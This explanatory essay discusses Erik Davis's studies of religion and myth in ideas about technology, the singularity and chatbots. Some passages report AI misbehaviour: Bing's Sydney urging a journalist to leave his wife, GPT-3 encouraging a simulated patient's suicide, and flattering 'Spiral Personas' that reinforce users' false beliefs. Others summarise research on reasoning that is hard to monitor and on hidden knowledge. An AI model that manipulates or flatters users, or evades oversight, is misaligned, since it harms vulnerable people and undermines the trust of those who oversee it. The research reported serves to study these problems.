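# Erik Davis on religion, myth and mysticism in artificial intelligence and the singularity

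## What does Erik Davis mean by "techgnosis", and where does the singularity fit in?

Erik Davis (born 1967) is a Californian writer and scholar of religion who studies the religious ideas that people bring to technology. He began as a cultural journalist around 1990, covering music, television and computing for the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly. His first book, *TechGnosis: Myth, Magic, and Mysticism in the Age of Information*, came out in 1998, with new editions in 2004 and 2015. His *CV* lists a degree in English from Yale and a 2015 doctorate in religion from Rice University. He also wrote *High Weirdness: Drugs, Esoterica, and Visionary Experience in the Seventies* (2019), according to CCCB Lab's short biography, *Erik Davis*. Since 2021 he has published his essays on language models in his newsletter, *Burning Shore*. These models are programs that learn from very large amounts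 of text to predict what comes next, which lets them converse.

"Techgnosis" is Davis's word for the mystical and mythical impulses that people bring to information technology. It joins "technology" to *gnosis*, the Greek for knowledge, and alludes to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that sought liberation from the material world through secret knowledge. Davis applies the word particularly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and to the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer foresee the human future. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term "singularity" this sense. Davis holds that both ideas carry older religious patterns, whether or not their believers know it.

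### The argument of the book

Davis has always been reluctant to reduce *TechGnosis* to a thesis. When asked for one in an online discussion, Castellani's *Erik Davis* (2000), he first compared the book to a game of pinball. He then said that technology has not driven out mythical, magical and religious thinking, and that ideas about communications technology draw heavily on it.

Davis starts from the claim that each significant new communication device, from the talking drum to the pager, partly rebuilds the self and its world. Laetus in Praesens' *TechGnosis* (2007), a commentary on Davis's book, reproduces the passage. A telegraph or a computer network in effect opens a new space, and nobody yet knows what it contains. People fill it with hopes and fears drawn from stories they already have.

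Electricity is Davis's favorite case. The telegraph carried messages from people who were not there, and the Spiritualists, followers of a popular 19th-century movement who believed the dead could speak to the living, called their practice a "celestial telegraph." In a review written for *The Guardian* when the book was new, and later reposted as *techgnosis* (2017), Simon Reynolds notes that the movement's leading periodical was *The Spiritual Telegraph*. He also mentions a darker case from the book, a man who believed, within a few years of the telephone's invention, that his enemies were using it to send evil suggestions into his brain.

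Finally, Davis argues that myths in turn shape technology. In *Techgnosis* (1994), the essay that grew into the book, he points to the novelist William Gibson, whose fictional "cyberspace" gave journalists, lawyers and computer scientists a shared idea of what they were working on. He also quotes the interface designer Alan Kay, who wrote that if a computer screen is to resemble magical paper, the magical part is what matters. This is the least supported part of Davis's argument, because the examples show that designers borrowed words and images from fiction and magic but not that engineers would have built a different machine without them.

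### Gnostics and Extropians

The wish to escape the body is an example of Davis's method. In the 1994 essay he describes a pessimistic form of gnosis which taught that the world is a trap ruled by the demiurge, an ignorant and often malevolent lesser god, while the true God is far away. It also taught that each person carries a buried spark of light and must awaken it to hear the true God's call. In the book he describes the urge to overcome the body's natural limits through a godlike mind as especially characteristic of Gnosticism, and says that this urge now takes a technological form.

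His main example is the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described them as California-based futurists who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Davis writes, in extracts quoted by Laetus in Praesens, that they were planning for the day when technology would become "the ultimate escape hatch" from the earth and the body. On his account, they divided the person into a faulty biological brain and an array of codes and rules, which they took to be the real and potentially immortal self. The body thus corresponds to the Gnostics' prison and the code to their spark, and uploading the mind to a machine replaces the ascent to heaven.

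The Extropians are a useful case because they were materialists. *TechGnosis* also covers Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing that a spacecraft traveling with the comet Hale-Bopp would collect them, but Heaven's Gate was a religion by any definition. Davis makes a more interesting claim in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Erik Davis*, that information technology lets even hard-core materialists entertain the old dream that the self can escape death.

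Max More, a leading Extropian who dates his early definition of transhumanism to 1990 (*The Philosophy of Transhumanism*), replied in *Transhumanists vs. Mysterians on The Posthuman Condition* (2000) to a magazine column by Davis. He called Davis's picture of the Extropians a straw man. Extropians expect neither paradise nor perfection, he wrote, since both "belong to religious myths"; they expect continual progress, with some conflict and struggle. He added that transhumanist views fit well with functionalism, the position that consciousness is a comprehensible process in certain complex physical systems. He expected science to show that dualistic ideas of the self were outdated.

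More's reply weakens part of the comparison. A future of endless improvement does not closely resemble a return to the divine light, and a functionalist does not believe in a separate soul that could be set free. But in the same text More looked forward to "postbiological life," opposed aging and death, and wanted to repair the flaws that mindless evolution left in people. This comes close to the Gnostic complaint that an ignorant god botched creation, except that More blamed evolution. Davis's reading therefore seems sound about what the Extropians wanted to escape, but much weaker about the future they hoped for.

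Other critics noticed the hostility to the body without invoking Gnosticism. Mark Dery called it "body-loathing" in his book *Escape Velocity*, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. Davis uses Gnosticism to give the attitude a history and to explain its appeal more sympathetically. He thinks dreams of leaving the earth express a homesickness that many people feel, religious or not.

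### The Omega Point

The religious idea closest to the singularity in Davis's work comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit paleontologist whose superiors forbade him to publish his speculations about evolution. Davis explains them in *The Omega Network* (2008), a reworking of part of *TechGnosis* for the French art magazine *Palais*. Teilhard believed that consciousness grows as matter becomes more complex, from rocks through plants and animals to the human brain. Language and media then link human minds into a further layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere. Machines are also part of this process, and they eventually join into a single vast mechanism. The process ends at the Omega Point, where matter and mind converge, Christ appears and the material cosmos passes into spirit.

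Davis writes that this "clearly foreshadows" the singularity. In both, technology carries evolution forward, many separate developments converge, and history as people have known it ends. Davis does not treat the resemblance as a refutation, and he grants that there are compelling technological and even scientific reasons to imagine such a convergence. But he does not mention that Teilhard knew from his theology what would come at the end, while the singularity is by definition a point past which forecasts fail. A person can expect a singularity without supposing that it will be good or that anyone intended it.

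The philosopher Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that the resemblance reflects real descent. He considers Teilhard almost surely the first to discuss an acceleration of technology toward a kind of singularity. He traces the idea from Teilhard to the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who refined it in 1986, and from them to the roboticist Hans Moravec. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a weaker version, in which evolution moves toward "our conception of God" without ever arriving. Steinhart adds that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. This strongly supports Davis, but Steinhart wants transhumanists to read Teilhard, so he replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" and sorts his stages of evolution under Kurzweil's six headings. Some of the likeness between Teilhard and Kurzweil is therefore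 Steinhart's own work, although the descent through Barrow and Tipler does not depend on it.

Davis updated the Teilhard text for 2008, with ten more years of the internet to look back on, so we can't assume its remarks on the singularity were in the first edition. In *Techgnostic Times* (2023), an essay prompted by the news that *TechGnosis* was in a data set for training AI, Davis wrote that the book "did not dwell much on artificial intelligence per se." Where it does discuss machine minds, it treats them mainly as mirrors. Davis argues that people who no longer find spirits in nature now see themselves reflected in machines and measure themselves against that reflection.

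### The 2015 afterword

Davis stated his method most openly in the *Techgnosis Afterword* (2015). He writes that religious visions are stories and constructions that people use to get by, and that so are worldviews built on science, including reductive ones presented as hard reality. He sets facts apart as "very special objects" that take painstaking methods to make. But once people spread facts through popular media or combine them into a complete picture of the world, they are telling a story again. A scientific worldview therefore cannot simply expose a religious one as a story, because it is a story too, and finding a religious pattern in a scientific worldview does not show that the science is wrong.

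Reynolds thought this was the book's one flaw. He objected that science and spirituality both aim at truth, and that an ironist who makes every assertion provisional is an enemy to both. Davis offered something of a reply in the 2000 discussion, saying that he cared more about how belief systems work than about whether they are true. That approach is reasonable for a historian of religion, but it is limiting when the belief is a forecast. The prediction that machines will outrun human understanding is either true or false, and tracing the idea's history does not show which.

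In the afterword, Davis predicted that the cheap sensors and chips then spreading into household objects would revive animism, the treatment of objects, animals or places as persons with a will of their own. He called the new version "anxious animism," because people would have to negotiate with devices, and dodge them, without always knowing whether a human was in control. He also expected paranoia. Nobody can know all the algorithms, companies and agencies that act on a networked life, so anyone who tries to map them must fill the gaps with imagination, and the results tend toward the occult. Davis considered paranoia "arguably rational" in such conditions.

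In an interview with Emerj, a technology outlet, Davis linked this to a theory from the anthropology of religion, which holds that natural selection favored ancestors who were too quick to detect a living agent, because a false alarm was less dangerous than a missed tiger. If so, people will see minds in responsive machines whether or not any are there. Rob Doyle, an Irish novelist who reassessed the book for the magazine *UnHerd*, thought this prediction had come true, citing how readily people project sentience and malice onto AI (Doyle 2023). Doyle also asserted that AI can never have these qualities, but Davis's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

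### Three senses of "weird"

In *High Weirdness* Davis gave the subject he had been covering since the 1990s a name, "weird", which he uses for a style of story, a kind of person and a feature of reality. The 2015 afterword already has examples of all three. The weird stories include the horror tales of H. P. Lovecraft and those about Slender Man, a faceless figure that internet users invented and elaborated together. For people, Davis mentions the Otherkin, an online subculture whose members believe they are not entirely human. For reality, he lists lucid dreams, placebo healings and near-death experiences, which any full account of the mind has to explain.

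The third sense is contentious. Davis asks only that researchers take such events seriously as experiences, which assumes nothing supernatural. Neutrality about belief is his working rule, but he sometimes breaks it. In the same afterword, he accuses organized skeptics of laying a smokescreen around parapsychology, and in the 2000 discussion he said he provisionally accepted the existence of an "energy body" that permeates the flesh.

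### Reception

*TechGnosis* had few reviews in the United States and a warmer reception in Britain. Publishers Weekly called the evidence "impressive, even exhausting" and Davis's position "sometimes opaque." The harshest review came from the New York paper *Newsday*. Davis seems to have enjoyed one line from it, which he has quoted from memory in two versions, one saying that the "smell" of the bong hangs over the prose and the other that the "stink" does.

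Other writers on technology praised the book in endorsements on the website of its publisher, Penguin Random House. The novelist Bruce Sterling ranks it among the best media studies books ever published. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff credits it with putting "today's obsession with the singularity" into perspective without condemning or worshipping it. Endorsements are advertising, but Rushkoff's shows that readers had come to use a 1998 book that said little about AI to think about the singularity. Doyle thinks the book has lasted because Davis was skeptical and never fully shared the techno-utopianism of the nineties. He also complains that it moves too quickly past its best ideas and that the afterwords are too long and slightly self-important.

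### Can the method be tested?

Davis wrote in 1994 that he wanted to "invoke a network of resonances" rather than analyze lines of influence. The German critic Walter Benjamin inspired this approach with his idea of the "constellation" that a historian's own era forms with an earlier one. For the book, Davis also borrowed tactics from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who read advertisements and gadgets as signs of deeper processes. Davis admitted in 2000 that reading technology this way is dangerous because it is always open to the charge of over-reading.

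The 1994 essay shows the danger. *Adventure*, a text-based computer game of the 1970s, opens with the player at the end of a road, surrounded by forest. Dante's *Inferno* opens with a traveler lost in a dark forest. Davis says the two resonate because both are coded spaces, with a second layer beneath the surface. But forests and second layers are both common. Davis also claims nothing about the game's programmers, so nothing a historian might discover about them could count against the comparison.

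The category is also very broad. Besides the pessimistic gnosis, in which the world is a trap, the essay describes an optimistic one, in which the world is a map of the divine. Techgnosis can therefore include both Teilhard, who praised matter, and the Extropians, who hoped to leave the flesh. In "The Spiritual Cyborg," which Davis considers the book's most important chapter, some people use even the bleakest scientific view of human beings as a tool of mystical liberation. It is hard to say what the term excludes if it can cover love of the world, flight from it and disbelief in spirits.

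Claims about influence are easier to check. Spiritualists named a periodical after the telegraph, and Steinhart traces a line from Teilhard to Moravec through books that anyone can read. Where there is no such link, a comparison needs a feature that both sides share and that ordinary hopes lack. Wanting a longer and healthier life is not specific enough, since nearly everyone wants that. The belief that one's true self is a pattern, and that the body is foreign to it, is much more specific, and a researcher could survey transhumanists to find out how many hold it.

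## Why does Davis compare chatbots to oracles, tricksters and spirit channels?

Davis first made these comparisons in "The Poison Processor," a 2021 essay for Burning Shore that reviewed the book *Pharmako-AI* (2020). The book lists K Allado-McDowell, who founded an artists' program at Google AI, as its only author, but GPT-3 produced most of the text. OpenAI opened this language model to a limited group of users in 2020.

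Each day for about two weeks, Allado-McDowell fed the model new passages and shaped the results into a chapter. The human's words are in bold. Sometimes Allado-McDowell begins a sentence and the model finishes it, and sometimes the machine text continues for pages without interruption. The title echoes the *Pharmako* books on psychoactive drugs by the poet Dale Pendell, and the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both poison and cure. The philosopher Jacques Derrida had applied that word to writing, so Davis thinks it suits a writing machine. He argues that GPT-3, like a drug, affects the people who take it in and gradually makes them less certain of who they are.

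Davis also tried GPT-3 himself, typing in some ideas about free speech and adjusting the settings for randomness and length. He eventually got a decently researched essay that traced free speech back to Greece and Rome, which reminded him of a student bluffing through a term paper. Then, in the middle of a fairly coherent argument, the text broke into a rant against anyone who claims to own words. The sudden change of voice made Davis feel that a person was lurking behind the language. He recognized this as an "agent-detecting animist hunch" and did not conclude that anyone was there. He wrote that GPT-3 can put language together but does not know how the world works. He mentioned a trial of the model as a medical chatbot in which it told a simulated patient to go ahead with suicide.

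### Oracles and channels

Allado-McDowell compares GPT-3 to an oracle, and Davis accepts the comparison because an oracle does not need a spirit. Someone can draw a few Tarot cards and interpret them, and the interpretation may be worth having whether or not anything supernatural chose the cards. *MIT Technology Review* had described GPT-3 as a vast scrapbook of snippets from the internet, and Davis suggested thinking of it as a "universal Tarot deck" instead.

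The voice of *Pharmako-AI* also reminded Davis of channeling, a practice prominent in the New Age movement of the 1980s in which people speak or write messages that seem to come from another being. He writes that channeled books tend to be declarative, abstract, metaphysical and repetitive, and to sound more like a group than an individual. Much of *Pharmako-AI* sounds the same to him.

A simpler explanation for this likeness is that GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and Allado-McDowell gave it mystical prose. Every year Allado-McDowell goes to the Amazon for a time to fast and to seek contact with "incorporeal entities." Davis's prompts about free speech produced a term paper and a rant. He comes close to this explanation when he guesses that the model was trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick, whose voice he also hears in the book.

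Davis nevertheless insisted that GPT-3 "generates the event we call meaning." He seems to mean that meaning happens when a reader interprets a text, whatever produced it. He also saw a danger in this, and asked whether people who already put blind faith in algorithms need more encouragement to find them enchanted.

### The golem and Sydney

By April 2023 ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar, and Davis was much more worried. In Burning Shore's *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023) he considers AI under his three senses of "weird", beginning with the weird stories people tell about it. The technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had recently compared language models to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore. Davis thought they had left out the best details. In many medieval versions, holy names written on the golem's forehead give it power, so the golem, like a language model, runs on language.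 In one tale Rabbi Loew orders his golem to bring water to the house and wakes to a flood, because it does not know when to stop.

Davis calls Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" the popular form of this story, although the cartoon comes from a poem by Goethe. He also considers it the original version of the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine ordered to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. The golem is a good example of what AI researchers call an alignment problem, because it bears no malice and does harm by following an order literally without understanding its purpose. But we can't learn from a legend how likely real systems are to fail this way.

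Davis then turns to Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. In early 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with it and asked about its "shadow self." The chatbot replied that it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation. It then declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The columnist Ezra Klein explained that Sydney was a system for predicting text, and that people have written many stories about sinister machines. When Roose asked for something weird, the system produced something like an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology gone wrong. Klein's explanation accounts for the sinister replies better than for the declaration of love, which a question about a shadow self does not obviously invite.

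Davis concludes from Klein that "there is no getting to the bottom of an AI chatbot." He compares it to Proteus, the shape-changing Greek sea god, because it can take on countless characters and simulates whichever one the user seems to want. People who question it about its hidden desires are likely to get their own stories back. If they ask it to explain its reasoning, as some computer scientists recommend for safety, they only get more performance. This is why Davis moves from the oracle to the trickster Hermes, who carries messages for the gods but is also a liar and a thief. A message from him may be valuable and still be false.

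Davis does not hold this view throughout the essay. A few paragraphs later he warns that "something abstract and alien" will grow behind the mask, with deeper goals that become harder and harder to see. Such goals could not exist if the masks were all there is.

### The quarrel over parrots

The linguist Emily M. Bender and other critics call language models stochastic parrots because they string words together by probability without understanding them. On this view, anyone who treats a chatbot as an oracle or a friend has fallen for the companies' marketing. Davis replies in the same essay that these critics overlook what post-structuralism, the French-influenced school of theory that included Derrida, taught about language. People do not invent the words they use or fully control them, he argues, so language was "already alien, machinic, and nonhuman" before any computer produced it. He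 adds that the criticism won't stop AI because it depends on a humanism that is falling apart.

Davis concedes more to the critics than his tone suggests. He agrees that a convincing chatbot "implies nothing about sentience" and that marketing will make people see persons in machines. In 2021 he had already accepted that GPT-3 does not know how the world works, which is close to Bender's main point. He disagrees with the critics about people, who he thinks are less in charge of their words than they suppose. But even if he is right, people still know that water is wet, and the theory of language he cites does not show that a program can know this.

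Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered Bender with a tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Davis has some sympathy for the idea that brains work by statistical guessing. He objects that Altman leaves out consciousness, since a parrot that is awake, and that dreams, loves and weeps, is very different from one that isn't. The objection is fair, but Davis gives no way to tell whether a given machine is conscious. He also rules out asking the machine, because he thinks its answers are performances.

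### Looking inside

Researchers have since found two ways to test whether anyone can fully understand a chatbot. They can compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behavior, and they can examine its internal workings directly, which is called interpretability research.

The reports are a poor guide. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes growing concern at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that these checks will stop working because models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6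 Sol. According to Anthropic's summary of a July 2026 paper, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing runs automatically.

These findings support Davis only in part. Researchers worry about losing the written reasoning because they have learned something from it, and a model that can report on a small part of its processing is doing more than performing.

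Interpretability research is a bigger problem for Davis's claim. A language model contains many small units called neurons, each of which responds to certain inputs and contributes to the output. Researchers long believed that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts, and that studying neurons directly was therefore almost useless. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread such evidence, and that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

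In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

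Others have since tested parts of the idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), who are Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, also call neurons predictable and easy to describe concisely.

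A model may be too big to understand even if each of its parts can be understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood.

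The results most relevant to Davis concern behaviors and knowledge hidden inside models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the retraining had hidden. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only questioned such a model would conclude that it lacked the knowledge, even though they could find it by looking inside.

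Davis was therefore right to distrust what chatbots say about themselves, but wrong to suggest that nothing else can be learned about them. His idea of the masks is better supported, because these researchers have found mechanisms and trained habits but no secret Sydney with desires of its own.

### Revelations on Reddit

In 2025 many people began announcing online that their chatbots had woken up. Adele Lopez studied them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an article on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. She read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts without AI assistance, in case the AI sabotaged the work. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April, mostly among users of ChatGPT 4o. Lopez suspects that an update OpenAI made to that model on March 27 caused the surge.

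The cases tend to follow the same pattern. A user reports an awakening, then starts posting jointly with the chatbot's persona and drops earlier interests. A project follows, such as a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights, or "seeds," which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half worked. Some users eventually copy messages back and forth so two personas can talk. The personas write constantly about recursion, consciousness and a quasi-religious symbol called the Spiral, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas.

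Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user and helps the persona spread. She attributes the behavior more to the persona than to the underlying model, and thinks it probably arose without a malicious plan. In the comments, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. In March 2026, in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she added that about 30% of cases led to a project. About half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since OpenAI retired 4o in August 2025, although the company brought the model back within days.

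Her evidence shows that the pattern exists, but not how harmful it usually is. She searched public posts, so her sample favors personas whose users publicize them. One reader objected to her statement that most cases were "clearly parasitic," and the article now reads "seem parasitic in nature to me." Another reader pointed out that parasites do not normally have willing hosts, while these users may believe they are helping a fellow being in distress.

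One story in Lopez's update closely fits Davis's account of the masks. A user who had spent six months believing that ChatGPT might be conscious confronted it, and it answered, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez does not trust this confession either, because she thinks the chatbot was probably still telling the user what they wanted to hear.

Davis responded in May 2026 in *No Apologies*, a Burning Shore newsletter, that he doesn't know what to make of Lopez's main argument. The transcripts again reminded him of 1980s channeling, with its abstraction, "techno-babble" and sing-song phrasing. He makes the comparison to take the phenomenon more seriously. He argues that even if the alien ambassadors are not real, channeling often is, as a process that emerges "at the edges of language, consciousness, split identity, and speech." Davis thinks chatbots, which draw on the noosphere, Teilhard's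 layer of linked human minds, may have opened the channels permanently.

The resemblance is harder to dismiss than it was in 2021, because many of these users had not asked for anything mystical. Lopez found that 4o takes up Spiral themes with very little prompting, and when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, their conversations drifted toward spirituality. This suggests that the tendency lies partly in the models. But they could have picked it up from New Age writing in their training data, in which case chatbots imitate channelers without going through anything like the same process.

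The comparison also leaves out that a channeler produces the message, usually in an altered state, while a chatbot user reads it on a screen, more like someone attending a séance than the medium. Some chatbot users do seem to enter altered states, however. One person who replied to Lopez's article described an episode from April to late June 2025 with grandiose delusions, a splitting personality and little need for food, and compared it to a trance. Another commenter called this textbook mania and advised seeing a psychologist.

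### Belief, illness and harm

In *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (2025), Samantha Lee Treasure collected examples of spiritual beliefs about AI that came without the delusions, paranoia or disorganized speech that psychiatrists look for in psychosis. She drew on posts from Reddit, YouTube, TikTok and Facebook and on a conversation with one man in Britain. She argues that people readily detect minds in things, and that AI's uncannily accurate predictions and glitches that look deliberate strengthen this tendency. One group formed around Leilan, a goddess who emerged from a word that made GPT-3 behave strangely. The group's website calls the project "visionary fiction," and Treasure admits that she can't tell how serious its followers are.

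Treasure's study supports Davis's view that these experiences deserve attention as religion, but she reports no clinical assessment of anyone, and posts cannot establish that their writers are well. Her British case also shows that a belief can harm someone who has no diagnosis. A man she calls William took advertisements and phone glitches as signs from a higher power. When his boss refused him leave for a trip that the signs seemed to point to, he quit his job and went. Nothing spiritually significant happened there, and he was looking for further signs on his phone when Treasure met him.

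The older clinical research that Treasure reviews shows that illness takes its content from current technology. In 2006 Lerner, Libov and Witztum described patients with schizophrenia who felt invisible internet energies acting on their bodies. These cases don't show that the internet made anyone ill. Chatbots could be more dangerous because they answer, and Lopez thinks most Spiral Personas reinforce false beliefs. The surge after an update to one model also suggests that a chatbot's design matters. But Lopez has no medical data on her 115 cases and wrote that she would like a psychiatrist to weigh in. She mentions outcomes ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one, but doesn't count either. Her figures therefore measure how far a style of belief has spread, not the rate of psychosis.

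Davis has not always taken chatbot speech so seriously. In *Empathy Boxed In*, which he published in Burning Shore around the beginning of December 2025, he defends empathy against conservative Christian writers who consider it a weakness or a sin. He cites a Philip K. Dick novel in which a character quotes St. Paul, who wrote that anyone who speaks in the tongues of angels but lacks love is only a clanging cymbal. Davis applies the phrase to androids, hostile Christian influencers and AI chatbots, all of which he treats as noise "signifying nothing."

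That is very close to the stochastic parrot criticism he had dismissed in 2023, and it came only five months before he wrote about channels opening for good. The two positions are partly compatible. Paul says that speech may be eloquent but loveless, and a chatbot could likewise produce text that means a great deal to its readers without caring about any of them. But Davis went further than Paul when he added "signifying nothing," which contradicts his earlier claim that GPT-3 generates meaning.

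## Does belief in the singularity shape how AI is built?

In the same 2023 Burning Shore essay that compares Sydney to Proteus, Davis describes the people who build chatbots. He starts with a remark by Klein, who had called the culture of the AI developers he knows "weirder than most folks can imagine" without giving details. Davis lists psychedelics, polyamory, projects for the Burning Man festival, experiments on their own bodies and social lives, and transhumanism. He places their philosophy somewhere between "merciless utilitarian rationalism," which judges actions by adding up their consequences, and a pleasure-seeking libertarianism. He adds that many of them have "fatalistic convictions" about an approaching singularity.

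Davis says it is impossible to know how this culture affects the development of AI, but he thinks it fair to say that many developers relish the race. He also argues that people with the singularity on their minds probably shouldn't manage AI's release into society, just as Christians who expect the rapture, when Christ will take believers up to heaven, shouldn't manage public land. This argument assumes that the culture does affect how AI is developed, which he says nobody can determine.

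The evidence for the portrait comes mostly from personal acquaintance, and some of it is circular. Davis relies on Klein's remark about developers, while Klein used Davis's definition of the weird in a column reprinted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*. Klein then interviewed Davis on his podcast on May 2, 2023 (Ezra's Bookshelf, *The Culture Creating A.I. Is Weird. Here's Why That Matters*, 2023). According to The New York Times' summary, published under the same title, they discussed how Silicon Valley's culture "has altered the trajectory of A.I. development." The summary treats this influence as settled, although Davis had called the question unanswerable three weeks earlier.

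In Galaxy Brain's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers San Francisco's AI scene, described huge salaries and a pride in being strange. The show's notes call the boom part gold rush, part ideology and part "quasi-religious devotion." That supports Davis's description, but money alone could explain much of what the developers do.

### James Watt and the rapture

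Davis writes that apocalyptic Christians got control of public land in the 1980s, when President Reagan made James Watt his Secretary of the Interior. Watt was a Pentecostal who wanted to open federal land to industry. He mentioned the Second Coming to Congress, but did not use it as an excuse to neglect conservation.

*Stewardship of the Land* (Fleetwood, 2021) reproduces the exchange from a House committee hearing on February 5, 1981. Representative Jim Weaver asked whether Watt believed in preserving some resources for later generations. Watt agreed, and said that a secretary must be a steward "for this generation as well as future generations." He did not know how many generations there would be "before the Lord returns," but said the country had to manage its resources so that they would have what they needed. He treated his uncertainty about the date as a reason to plan ahead. That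 March, he also told conservationists that mankind would depend on the earth "for generations to come," according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Watt Outlines Conservation Policy to Avert Crises* (1981). A press release is weak evidence of what he privately believed, but in these public statements he was not telling people that time was short.

Many journalists understood him to mean the opposite. Fleetwood quotes a *Washington Post* columnist who wrote that federal lands were "now under divine mandate to be bulldozed." McFadden repeats the misreading in the 2023 *New York Times* obituary, *James G. Watt, 85, Dies; Secretary Who Favored Developing Wilderness*, which quotes only the words about the Lord's return and suggests that they explained Watt's plans to loosen restrictions.

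A second version of the story is false. In 2004 the online magazine *Grist* reported that Watt had told Congress, "After the last tree is felled, Christ will come back," and the journalist Bill Moyers repeated the line. On February 4, 2005, *Grist* published a correction, reprinted by the blog Power Line, admitting that Watt had not said this to Congress. *Grist* had found the line in a book by Austin Miles, who attributed it to Watt but did not say that Watt spoke it before Congress. Eight days after the correction, Watt (2005) wrote in a newspaper column that he had "never thought, believed or said such words." In a statement on Beliefnet, Moyers said that he should have checked the quotation and had telephoned Watt to express his regret, but that he still found Watt's policies "abysmally at odds" with the Christian duty to care for the earth.

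Davis describes Watt as thinking that conservation "doesn't really matter because the rapture is nigh." He does not repeat the invented line, but his description is much closer to it than to what Watt said at the hearing.

Religion may have influenced Watt in a different way. Fleetwood points out that "stewardship" has two meanings among Christians. God places Adam in the garden of Eden to till and keep it, which suggests care, but also gives humanity dominion over the earth. Some conservative Christians also cite the Parable of the Talents, in which a master rebukes a servant for burying a coin instead of investing it, and conclude that God wants people to develop natural resources. Fleetwood argues that Watt used the word to reassure both camps. Watt's career was a more ordinary source of his policies. He had worked for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and then run a legal foundation that the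 mining industry funded.

The real Watt is therefore an awkward example for Davis. Watt's case suggests that religious language can make a policy more appealing when business already wants it. The same could be true of AI, where a company might talk about the singularity but build data centers for the money. Davis allows for this later in his essay, when he says that a "winner-take-all capitalist game" drives the technology, but he does not ask how much of AI's development belief would then explain.

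### Altman and the merge

Davis's main example of fatalism is an essay by Altman about people merging with machines. Davis doesn't date the essay, so a reader in 2023 could easily have taken it for a current statement by the head of the company behind ChatGPT. The Nation (2026) dates the essay to 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

In *The Merge*, Altman argues that the merger has already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He writes that it "probably cannot be stopped," and that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. People may be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence," like the small program that starts up a computer, and then fade away, or they may work out how to merge successfully. Davis concludes that Altman sees no possible accommodation between AI and the human mind, and expects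 AI to win.

Altman is fatalistic about the arrival of superhuman AI, but not about what happens next. He calls merging with it "probably our best-case scenario," because he thinks two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He hopes for "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being, and he ends by calling for worldwide coordination. Davis doesn't mention any of this. He dwells on a footnote in which Altman mourns his lost attention span, and is struck by the footnote's passivity. But in the sentence leading to that footnote, Altman writes that he was getting addicted to the internet until he "made a real effort to combat it."

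In 2017 Altman had predicted that things would get "a lot weirder." In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be." He now expected some people to choose the merger, which he had once considered the best hope for the species, and many others to go on living much as before. He also presented the feeds that had hooked him as a case of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term desires at the expense of their long-term ones. He was optimistic, perhaps too optimistic, but he did not propose surrendering to AI. He wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem and society to decide the limits within which people could use AI.

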